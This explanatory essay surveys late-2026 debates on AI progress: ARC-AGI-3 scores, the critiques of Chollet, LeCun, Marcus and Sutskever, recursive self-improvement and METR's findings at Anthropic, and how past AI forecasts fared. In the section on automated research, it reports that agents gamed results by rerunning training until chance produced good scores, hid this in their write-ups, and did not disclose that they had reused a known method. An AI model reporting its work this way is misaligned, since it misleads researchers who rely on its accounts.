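The Claude scores come from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the GPT-5.5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. In July, The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called the score of 7.8% "scandalous". By the end of the month, Claude Opus 5 had scored nearly four times as high.

Costs on these tests vary widely. The winning competition entry on ARC-AGI-2 cost $0.20 a puzzle. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize recorded scores of 37.6% for $2.20 a puzzle and 54% for about $30. Astra's two runs on ARC-AGI-3 cost about $26,000 and $19,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Human testers received about $12.78 per game, before bonuses. At that rate, $19,000 would pay for nearly 1,500 attempts, far more than one person would need to play the whole set.

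Astra was the same model in both set-ups, but the standard one let it carry forward only the notes it wrote, while OpenAI's also kept its hidden reasoning from earlier moves. Poor record-keeping therefore accounts for most of the points it lost in the standard set-up, which is closer to Patel's diagnosis than to Chollet's. Chollet told The Decoder that a developer's general settings are fair if every customer can use them and the developer did not design them for the test. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with the standard set-up.

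ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than machines. But in OpenAI's set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. This is strong evidence that a language model can learn unfamiliar rules from little experience, at least when the rules are fixed and the game has a definite end.

The action count doesn't include anything Astra learned before the game began. Once ARC-AGI-3 was public, developers could have built thousands of similar games for it to practice on. People also bring years of experience to the game, but not that kind of practice. Each version of the test has been hard for models at first, and then their scores have risen quickly. That fits Chollet's view that models need practice on each new kind of problem, but it also fits rapid general improvement. To separate the two explanations,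 researchers could release a fourth kind of test and immediately run existing models on it. High scores, with no more actions than people need, would refute Chollet's diagnosis, while another start near zero would support it.

As a remedy, Chollet proposes using a network to guide a search for short programs that reproduce the examples. With 100 possible operations at each of five steps, there are ten billion programs to try. If the network narrows each choice to five operations, only 3,125 programs remain, and a computer can test them all in moments.

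### Predicting the physical world

LeCun thinks intelligence needs a world model, an internal model that predicts what will happen next and what each possible action would change. He doubts that a system can learn a good one from text. He also objects to training networks to predict every pixel of a video. In a film of a car passing some trees, nobody can predict how each leaf will move, so a network trained to do so will waste much of its capacity on leaves.

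His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). One network, the encoder, turns the visible part of a video into a list of numbers. Another predicts the list that the encoder would produce for a hidden part. Training reduces the difference between this prediction and the encoder's actual list, so the encoder can leave out the leaves and keep the car. However, the encoder could produce the same list for every video, which would make the predictions accurate but useless. Some versions avoid this by using a slowly changing copy of the encoder to produce the list to be predicted.

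A robot can plan with such a model by predicting where many possible sequences of movements would lead. It makes the first movement of the most promising sequence, looks again and makes a new plan.

LeCun's former team at Meta tested this in 2025 with V-JEPA 2, a model trained on more than a million hours of video and then on about 62 hours of recordings of robot arms. In laboratories that were not in its training data, it picked up and placed a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. These results are impressive for so little robot data, but the researchers had to provide pictures of intermediate goals, and the model took about 16 seconds to plan each movement.

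LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026. The company planned to do basic research for a long time before selling anything. Its funding is evidence of investors' confidence, and the robot results are Meta's, so neither shows that AMI's own systems work.

Sutton shares some of LeCun's doubts. In the Sequoia interview, he said that AI still cannot learn a model of its surroundings and then plan with it, and Javed added that AI cannot invent the concepts such a model needs. Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is a counterexample in a small world. It wrote down each game's rules in a shorthand it had invented, kept track of positions, and used this information to plan several moves ahead. But the games are more predictable than the real world, because they always respond in the same way to the same action.

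Other companies build robot controllers on top of models trained on text and images. Researchers could compare the two approaches on housework by training both robots on the same amount of robot data and testing them in unfamiliar kitchens. LeCun's case would be much stronger if the JEPA robot broke fewer plates and needed less new data in each home. If the language-based robot did equally well, it would be hard to argue that a language model is the wrong starting point.

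### Combining networks with explicit symbols

Marcus thinks networks are bad at applying a rule to every possible case. In a demonstration from the 1990s, he trained a small network to copy binary numbers, showing it only even ones, which all end in 0. When he gave it an odd number, it ended its copy with 0. A one-line program that outputs whatever it receives would not make this mistake.

He therefore recommends neurosymbolic systems, in which a network handles messy inputs such as speech and pictures while a symbolic part applies exact rules. He told Communications of the ACM that generative AI suits pattern recognition but not the formal reasoning that chess requires. He wrote in Fortune (2025) that the industry had invested about half a trillion dollars in the idea that more data and chips would be enough to reach AGI, and that he had long considered this idea unlikely to work.

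Models that run code or use a proof checker such as Lean already qualify as neurosymbolic if the term covers any network that works with a symbolic tool. In one experiment that ARC Prize describes, Astra could run its own programs. For a maze game, it wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the movements of patrols. It then wrote a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. Tycho, a system listed on the ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard, similarly turns its theory of a game into a program and tries to prove the theory wrong. Its developers report a score of 100% on the public games, though ARC Prize has not verified this.

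These systems support Marcus's view that symbols are useful more than his view that engineers need to design a new kind of AI around them. Astra wrote its own rules and tools. In the runs in the table, it apparently could not execute code, but it still played almost perfectly by writing symbols in its notes. It would not qualify under a stricter definition that requires a built-in symbolic part.

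A symbolic tool also helps only after someone has put the problem into symbols. A program can check a route through a maze, but it can't check whether a customer's complaint is reasonable until someone has defined "reasonable". The best evidence for the stricter version of Marcus's claim would be a system with a built-in symbolic part that beat a similarly expensive language model, even when that model could use all its tools, on problems much longer than those in training. A language model that correctly multiplied numbers of any length without tools would be evidence against it.

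### Sutskever and the return to research

Sutskever makes the broadest criticism. In November 2025 he told Patel that models "generalize dramatically worse than people", meaning that they apply much less of what they learn to new situations. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it. Another student who practises for only 100 hours and does well will probably have the better career. Models get even more practice than the first student.

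In his view, research ideas drove progress until about 2020, when scaling took over because it offered companies a safe way to invest. He thinks 100 times as much compute would improve the models but not transform them, so progress again depends on new ideas. His company, Safe Superintelligence, is looking for them, but he has not explained his proposed remedy in enough detail for others to test it.

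The record partly supports him. Reasoning models, which ended the slowdown of 2024, began as a research idea. Small models have also produced surprising results. Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model, which has only seven million parameters and repeatedly revises its own answer, scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 in 2025, more than many large language models of the time. But it can solve only the kinds of puzzle it was built for, and Claude Opus 5 has since scored more than twice as high.

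Sutskever's claim is hard to test because new ideas and greater scale usually arrive together. MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that most gains in training efficiency over the past decade came from methods that help more as compute increases. To test the claim properly, a developer would have to train a model with ten times the compute and no new methods, then try it on kinds of work it wasn't trained for. Sutskever would be wrong if the gap between the model's performance on familiar and unfamiliar work closed. Commercial developers have little reason to run this experiment because they would have to leave out their own best ideas.

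### Can scaling, tools and reinforcement learning fill the gaps?

The opposing view is that developers can supply all these abilities by improving what they already have. Alex Reisner attacked that approach in a July 2026 article in The Atlantic, *Generative AI Is an Engineering Disaster*. He argues that the technology "does not scale", a phrase that covers three separate complaints.

Critics say each new user of ordinary software costs less to serve than the last, whereas AI companies need more chips as use grows. That is broadly true, but it does not make the business impossible, because a given level of performance keeps getting cheaper and Anthropic already earns more than it spends on compute.

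The second complaint, from Reisner, is that computation grows with the square of the text's length. Only part of the computation grows this way. In a typical network with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, that part is about 1% of the total for a text of 1,000 tokens, and it equals the rest only at about 107,000 tokens. The complaint therefore matters for an agent with a very long memory, but hardly at all for a short question.

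The third is that larger models bring diminishing returns, which the Chinchilla formula also predicts. But Reisner overstates this when he writes that techniques for improving efficiency have not brought significant gains. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates, which imply that better methods halve the compute needed for a given performance every six to eight months, or reduce it by a factor of 23 to 64 in three years. MIT FutureTech's finding suggests that these gains may shrink if compute stops growing.

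Even if Reisner is wrong about cost, scaling may not give models the abilities they lack. The best evidence that it can is the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores from under 1% to 99.9% within months, although outsiders don't know how much of that came from scale and how much from new training methods. But models have passed one supposedly decisive test after another and still do some work badly, which is the best evidence that scaling can't supply what's missing. Patel admits that if he had seen Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of all office work. He expects that by 2030 models will have made great progress on continual learning but will again turn out to lack something else.

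If several more generations of models set records on tests but still could not learn an ordinary office job, it would be hard to argue that the current approach is enough. The critics would have to give up most of their diagnoses if one of those models learned such a job from the instructions and corrections that a new employee gets. Some enthusiasts think that AI systems that do research will find any missing ideas themselves. Patel considers this implausible, because systems that cannot learn as well as a child would have to solve a problem that has occupied people for most of a century.

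## Could AI speed up its own improvement enough to overcome the limits?

AI systems that were good at AI research could look for the missing abilities themselves and get more out of scarce text and chips. The resulting models would be even better at research. People call this recursive self-improvement, but they disagree about what counts. In a July note, METR (2026) pointed out that some people use the term for any feedback from models to their successors, and others only for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses it only for a system that designs and develops its own successor without human help, and the company says it has not reached that point.

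By the loosest definition, AI self-improvement has already begun, because developers use models to write code for the next ones. It could lead to three outcomes. Progress could speed up temporarily, until the easy gains run out. It could stay faster for years without accelerating further. Or it could become runaway growth, in which each improvement arrives sooner than the last, even if people add no more staff or chips.

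### Why the loop can grow or fade

Researchers measure progress in AI software by algorithmic efficiency. When efficiency doubles, developers need half as much training compute to reach the same performance. The return to research is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles. The return is 1 if each doubling of efficiency takes twice as much research as the one before, about 0.63 if it takes three times as much, and about 1.7 if it takes 1.5 times as much.

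Now suppose that AI does all the research, and that every doubling of efficiency also doubles the research it does each month. The first doubling takes 12 months. If the second requires three times as much research, it takes 18 months, even though the AI works twice as fast.

| Doubling of efficiency | Each needs 3 times as much research | Each needs twice as much | Each needs 1.5 times as much |
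|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 18 months | 12 months | 9 months |
| Third | 27 months | 12 months | 6.8 months |
| Fourth | 41 months | 12 months | 5.1 months |
| Fifth | 61 months | 12 months | 3.8 months |

In the last column, the times shrink so quickly that any number of doublings would fit into four years. A real system would run into some physical limit first, but it could improve enormously before then.

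The table assumes that research effort keeps pace with efficiency. If each doubling of efficiency raised research effort by only 41%, the second doubling in the last column would take 12.7 months and the third 13.5, so progress would slow there too. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore multiplies the return to research by how strongly research effort responds to better software. If this product, the strength of the loop, is above 1, the acceleration sustains itself. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a similar measure called a reproduction number, like the number of people each patient infects in an epidemic.

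### Scarce compute and harder ideas

AI researchers test their ideas by training networks, which takes compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments. If a laboratory has enough chips to run 100 experiments a week, and AI increases the number of ideas worth testing from 100 to 1,000, it can still test only 100 a week. The laboratory gains only if AI chooses better experiments or reduces the compute each one needs.

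Nobody knows how far good judgement can replace experiments. Cunningham and colleagues review one attempt to estimate this, which was inconclusive. Small experiments need little compute, but they can mislead because many of the most valuable methods of the past decade work best at large scale. If the same is true of future methods, AI could invent excellent ones that bring little benefit until developers have enough compute to use them.

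Ideas also tend to get harder to find. Economists have found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors requires more and more research, presumably because people make the easier discoveries first. Some improvements have a fixed limit. If a program uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, no amount of research can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. AI is likely to be best at this kind of tuning, because a computer can measure the result. Cunningham and colleagues expect this to cause "growth spurts", which stall unless AI also speeds up the harder parts of research.

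Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson were more optimistic about returns in a 2025 report for the research group Forethought. They found that AI software had probably improved faster than research effort had grown, which implies a return above 1. But they measured research effort by the number of human researchers, and developers now also use many more chips for experiments. If those chips contributed much of the improvement, research effort grew faster than the number of researchers, and the true return is lower than they estimated.

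### What METR found at Anthropic

The strongest evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team spent 11 weeks at the company, until 29 October, and took no payment. They worked about as many hours as two and a half full-time employees, held about 15 interviews, and saw internal data on training, compute, staff numbers and unreleased models.

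METR estimates that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025. The public case for this estimate rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores on that index rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

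When METR included models from all developers, the speed-up was only 1.4-fold. METR suggested that the difference may exist because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Mowshowitz adds that the released models alone could be read as showing a single jump in the spring and no lasting change of pace. The acceleration is much clearer when unreleased models are included.

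Anthropic's faster pace may not be due to AI, because the company also had more chips and staff. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up, but called this very uncertain. Anthropic's engineers were merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In an earlier note, METR (2026) cautioned that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. If coding had taken up half of researchers' time, they would be about 2.8 times as productive (the square root of eight) under one standard formula, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

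Outsiders cannot check most of the key evidence because Anthropic redacted it. The company told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but according to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR reported no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but the public has to take its word on this question, which matters most for whether the speed-up will last.

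An earlier disagreement shows how much redactions can hide. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version of the same document, Anthropic called it plausible that it had passed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but says the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

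Anthropic's policy sets that threshold at overall progress at twice the best sustained pace from before AI contributed much to research, if AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argued from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. She also quoted a securities filing from the same week, in which Anthropic said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

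### Can agents do a whole research project?

Doubling the pace does not require AI to run research by itself. At Anthropic, people can choose the direction and check the results while agents do much of the work in between. Runaway growth would require agents to work with much less human involvement, because people would otherwise become the bottleneck. Two studies from 2026 tested whether agents could do research without people.

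*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which models had to invent a better method for the later stages of training. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time and no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that teaches a model from its own mistakes, which neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after the researchers adjusted for its slower training. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

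Both models also exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a good score. Fable 5's working notes described these reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its final write-up barely mentioned them. A laboratory using such models would have to check everything they reported, which would take up part of the time saved.

Newer models did better, though the human paper was probably in their training data. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly rebuilding the human method, without disclosing this. Fable 5.1 tried to rebuild it but gave up after several disappointing experiments. So these models struggled both to find a good idea and to carry it out. But the test covers only one invention, which the researchers chose because it had worked. Human researchers also have many ideas that fail, and few could be sure of matching a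 particular published success with a fixed amount of chip time.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used broader questions. For each of two unpublished papers, the team gave the central question to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for using the model and further credit for experiments. The researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as if reviewing them for a leading conference. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the reviewers rejected both of the agents' papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

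The agents had proposed ideas close to those of the human researchers, then dismissed them after tests on tiny or artificial datasets. Both gave up their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They had AI reviewers assess their drafts dozens of times, but no review recommended acceptance. They mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own software, it failed in much the same ways.

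Two projects are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach, but bias alone probably doesn't explain scores this low. Stronger models have appeared since both studies, so the results apply to the agents of mid-2026 and are weak evidence of how soon such agents might succeed.

### How strong is the loop?

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He expects very rapid progress without an explosion, but says he could be wrong. The essay's chart of the loop's strength links to a model from the Elasticity Institute, Cunningham and colleagues' group.

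Their own calculation puts the loop much closer to the threshold. They assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, so the return to research is 1. They also estimate that each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score on Epoch AI's index. The loop would then sustain itself if each extra point raised research effort by about 15%.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025. Anthropic's engineers said a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which gives a loop strength of 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overestimated the gain.

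The result also depends on how much of the research effort comes from staff. If staff account for a third of it and computing power for the rest, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises total research effort only 1.6-fold. The table shows the result for different inputs.

| Gain in staff productivity | Share of research due to staff | Growth in efficiency per year | Loop strength | Loop would need to be |
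|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | All | 3-fold | 0.56 | 1.8 times stronger |
| 4-fold | One third | 3-fold | 0.19 | 5.3 times stronger |
| 2-fold | One third | 3-fold | 0.09 | 11 times stronger |
| 4-fold | One third | 10-fold | 0.39 | 2.5 times stronger |
| 4-fold | All | 10-fold | 1.18 | Already self-sustaining |

The second and third rows nearly reproduce Naam's range, though he may not have used these inputs. The inputs are reasonable, because one estimate puts salaries at about a third of the cost of developing a model, and technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4- to twofold. But the tenfold growth in efficiency also comes from a published estimate, and using it roughly doubles the strength of the loop. Research effort may also have grown more than threefold, which would weaken the loop. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute spent on running coding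 models had grown 100-fold in six months.

Such estimates do not depend on the scale of Epoch AI's index, even though, as Lewis argued, the index has no natural units. If Epoch AI doubled all its scores, each point would add about half as much research, but each doubling of efficiency would add twice as many points, so the strength of the loop would stay the same. A more serious problem is that the index combines benchmark scores, and the agents in the two studies did badly at parts of research that few benchmarks test.

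Drawing a straight line through the data is riskier, because an average of 9% per point hides any recent change. Suppose the first ten points made staff 1.5 times as productive and the last six multiplied that by 2.7. The total gain would still be fourfold, but each recent point would have added about 18%, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point is rising, so they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

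The time axis is also a problem. Naam argued in September that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Epoch AI had already found an acceleration, but it came from reasoning models, so it is not evidence of a feedback loop. METR's later finding depends partly on unreleased models, which a chart of public models would miss.

### Temporary, sustained or runaway?

A loop that can't sustain itself can still speed up progress a lot while people keep adding staff and chips. Suppose each improvement leads to another half as large, which means the loop has a strength of 0.5. An improvement of 1 then brings further improvements of 0.5, 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2, so the loop doubles the pace of progress in the long run. In general, a loop with strength *s* multiplies the pace by 1/(1 − *s*), as long as *s* is below 1.

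Naam's estimate corresponds to a strength of 0.1–0.2, which would make progress only 11–25% faster. If AI caused 80% of the 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic, it raised the pace about 1.7-fold, which implies a strength of about 0.4. The same calculation with the 1.4-fold figure for all developers gives about 0.24, slightly above the top of Naam's range. METR's finding suggests that Naam may have underestimated the loop's strength, but it does not show that the strength has reached 1.

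The finding does not establish sustained faster progress either. The formula describes steady growth over many years, while METR measured about one year. If coding agents gave researchers a single large boost, progress could double for a year or two and then slow as the easy gains ran out. Cotra's headline warning, that simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, applies only if the acceleration compounds, and a single doubling of the pace cannot show that it will. To find out, METR would have to repeat its measurement and correct for growth in chips and staff. If the pace stayed at about double, that would point to sustained faster progress. If it kept rising faster than those inputs could explain, that would suggest the loop was approaching 1.

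The failed research projects are evidence that runaway growth has not begun, because they show that agents still needed people for important parts of research. They are still compatible with a long period of faster progress with people in charge. METR's researchers found none of the proposed bottlenecks overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long, rapid acceleration, though nobody has demonstrated one.

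Faster progress in AI research might also stay narrow. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in work that a computer can check, such as software and mathematics, than in AI's abilities as a whole. This could produce many more theorems without making AI a dependable office worker. But narrow progress could also lead to broader abilities. A narrow system searching for higher benchmark scores might discover how to make a model learn on the job from a few examples, which is the ability Patel says is missing.

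## How well have sceptics and enthusiasts predicted progress?

Some forecasters expect AI to take over AI research in 2027, while the typical expert puts AGI around 2050. Past forecasts might help us decide whom to believe, but only if they were specific and had a date. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that in September 2024 Marcus rebuked an OpenAI employee for "misleading" the public by suggesting that AI might one day prove the hypothesis. The rebuke looks bad now, but Marcus gave no deadline or probability, so we can't count it as a failed forecast. Even when a forecaster does give a probability, one surprise proves little, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

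### Marcus's bet and Brooks's scorecard

On the first day of 2025, Marcus published 25 predictions for the year, sorted by confidence. He was highly confident that AGI would not arrive, that models would keep inventing facts, and that agents would attract a lot of hype but remain unreliable outside narrow uses. He was right on all three, but in each case he was predicting that things would stay as they were for another year, which is usually a safe forecast.

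His bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, is a harder test. At the end of 2024 they agreed on ten tasks. Brundage wins if a panel of judges decides that AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. Seven are things that skilled people do routinely or could learn to do:

- follow the plot of a new film
- answer questions about a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
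- learn a new video game within hours
- write legal briefs without inventing cases
- produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- translate any published proof into a form that a computer can check

The other three are to write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage can therefore win only if AI does at least one of these.

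Brundage will give $20,000 to charity if he loses, while Marcus will give $2,000 if Brundage wins. At those odds, Brundage needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even. If each task independently had an 80% chance of success, his chance of winning would be 68%.

With a year left, both men could still win. Astra's near-perfect play on ARC-AGI-3 suggests that models can learn new games, and OpenAI's model has translated many of its own proofs into Lean. The judges might also accept one of the 2026 proofs as a Nobel-calibre discovery, although there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics. But a 91% chance looks too high, because "bug-free" is a strict standard. Cotra noted in March that agents had written a web browser and other large programs, though not perfectly.

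The roboticist Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes Roomba vacuums, published a list of dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has graded them every New Year since. In most of them, he said that something would not happen before a given year. For instance, he predicted that no robot able to get around almost any American home would go on sale before 2030, even at a high price. Such a forecast can fail only if progress is faster than expected, and progress in robotics has mostly been slow.

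One of his forecasts about cars was too pessimistic. He expected that no driverless taxi service in a major US city would let passengers choose their pick-up and drop-off points freely before 2032, but Waymo was offering something very close to that years earlier. He also predicted that the next big idea in AI "beyond deep learning" would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and he counts language models as fulfilling this prediction. That is generous, since language models are a product of deep learning. Few of his 2018 predictions concerned language, so his record is weak evidence of whether he could have foreseen ChatGPT.

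### What developers said would happen by now

AI developers' best-known forecasts for 2025 did badly. *Four Predictions on How AI Will Transform Your World This Year* (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy, 2026) reports that Musk expected chatbots to become smarter than humans that year, Altman expected autonomous AIs to enter the workforce, and Amodei expected AI to be writing 90% of all software code by the end of the year. In mid-January 2026, it concluded that none of this had happened.

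The three men were not equally confident. Altman wrote that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025 and materially change companies' output. Amodei said in March 2025 that he thought AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. He later said this was true at Anthropic and some of its customers, a much narrower claim than most people had understood him to make.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five forecasts by September. Only the forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad had come true. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, which are probably more extreme than most, so this one-in-five success rate may not be typical.

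Developers were also sometimes too cautious. In November 2025, OpenAI expected only "very small discoveries" in 2026, but its model proved the Unique Games Conjecture that year. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) called the Riemann hypothesis an "unreasonable challenge" for Claude, but Alpöge and Claude proved it three months later.

### AI 2027 and its revisions

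The most detailed forecast of fast progress is AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published with four co-authors in April 2025. In it, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027, then AI research, and has AI far beyond human ability by the end of that year. The authors think this would be extremely dangerous. They never presented the dates as certain, and Kokotajlo and his co-author Eli Lifland introduced the scenario with the words "We are highly uncertain, of course".

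Kokotajlo had a good record. In 2021 he predicted how AI would develop up to 2026, and Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* said that four years later his forecast could pass for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history". That verdict is not independent, since its author also worked on AI 2027.

The forecasters have since moved their dates in both directions. They define an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a leading company would rather fire all its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. According to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for this moved from late 2029 at the start of 2026 to mid-2028 by April.

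In August the forecasters graded their own scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). For each measure, they compared the actual change with the change they had predicted, so a gain of seven points against a predicted ten would count as 70% of the predicted pace. Overall, progress ran at 70–90% of the predicted pace, depending on which measures they included and how they combined them. They thought the section on early 2026, about automated coding, had held up very well. But China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, as they had predicted it would by mid-2026. Their largest error was predicting a rise in public concern that did not show up in their chosen survey.

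Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) brought their dates forward again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. They now think that AI will probably surpass the best human teams at AI research in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down. In August, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They changed their minds because METR's findings at Anthropic imply that AI is speeding up research by about 1.7 times, which is five months ahead of the scenario.

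That figure is very uncertain. Even if METR's guess about AI's share is right, its plausible range for the total speed-up would put AI's own effect between 1.2 and 2.6 times. The scenario's most important predictions are for 2027, so its record so far mostly covers the easier ones.

### Cotra's 24-hour forecast

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence that the longest 50% time horizon METR reported by the end of the year would be 24 hours. She gave it a 20% chance of falling below 15 hours and a 20% chance of exceeding about 40.

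METR then estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours. On 5 March Cotra wrote that her software forecasts already seemed "much too conservative", and guessed that models' true time horizon would pass 100 hours by December.

Most of the difference comes from the doubling time. She used an estimate of about 4.8 hours for Claude Opus 4.5's horizon. Thirteen months of growth would raise that to about 17 hours if the horizon doubled every seven months, and to about 59 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Her median was close to the slower trend, with a small allowance for the faster one.

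The best models can now finish tasks that take people about a working week, so the forecast of 24 hours was probably too low. METR's measurements are unreliable for tasks that long, so nobody can judge the forecast precisely. If an estimate of 40 hours were off by up to a factor of 2.3, the error ErnestScribbler considered, the true value could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours. No published measurement yet supports the revised guess of more than 100 hours.

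Her other forecasts had mixed results. She was about 80% sure that by the end of 2026 AI would still be unable to write a paper from scratch that was fit for a top journal in mathematics or theoretical computer science. The Unique Games proof makes that forecast hard to defend, however badly written the paper was. She was equally sure that AI would not match top players at the strategy game Slay the Spire 2. Models' weak results on the hardest setting of Slay the Spire suggest she was right.

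She also gave a 10% chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research in 2026. In March she still thought this was about right, writing in Planned Obsolescence that she saw no solid trend that ruled it out. It has not happened, but events given a 10% chance should fail to happen nine times in ten.

### What large groups expected

A group's forecasts are less likely to reflect one person's luck. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament collected forecasts from 169 people, some of them specialists and others "superforecasters", who had been unusually accurate in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. The table shows the probability each group gave to the AI outcomes that occurred.

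| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (multiple-choice exam) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Based on the superforecasters' forecasts, the chance of all four outcomes happening would be about one in 32,000 if they were independent. Based on the specialists' forecasts, it would be about one in 500. But better language models caused all four outcomes, so the forecasters made something closer to one large error than four separate ones. Both groups were too optimistic about cheap green hydrogen and about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

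A survey that asked 421 people to predict AI progress in 2025 produced much better benchmark forecasts. Most respondents found the survey through posts on X and a newsletter from the forecasting site AI Digest. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, which made them far more bullish than the public. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results.

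| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (1 = strong human solution) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
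| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

In spring 2026, forecasters again seemed to be underestimating progress. Between 20 April and 11 May, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel to forecast the longest 80% time horizon that METR would record by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 hours among superforecasters. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

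Surveys about AGI are much harder to score. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey with 475 respondents, about two-thirds of them academics. 76% said that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question had no deadline, and people could disagree about whether reasoning models count as a current approach. The result shows that many researchers doubted the leading companies' strategy, but nothing so far has proved them right or wrong.

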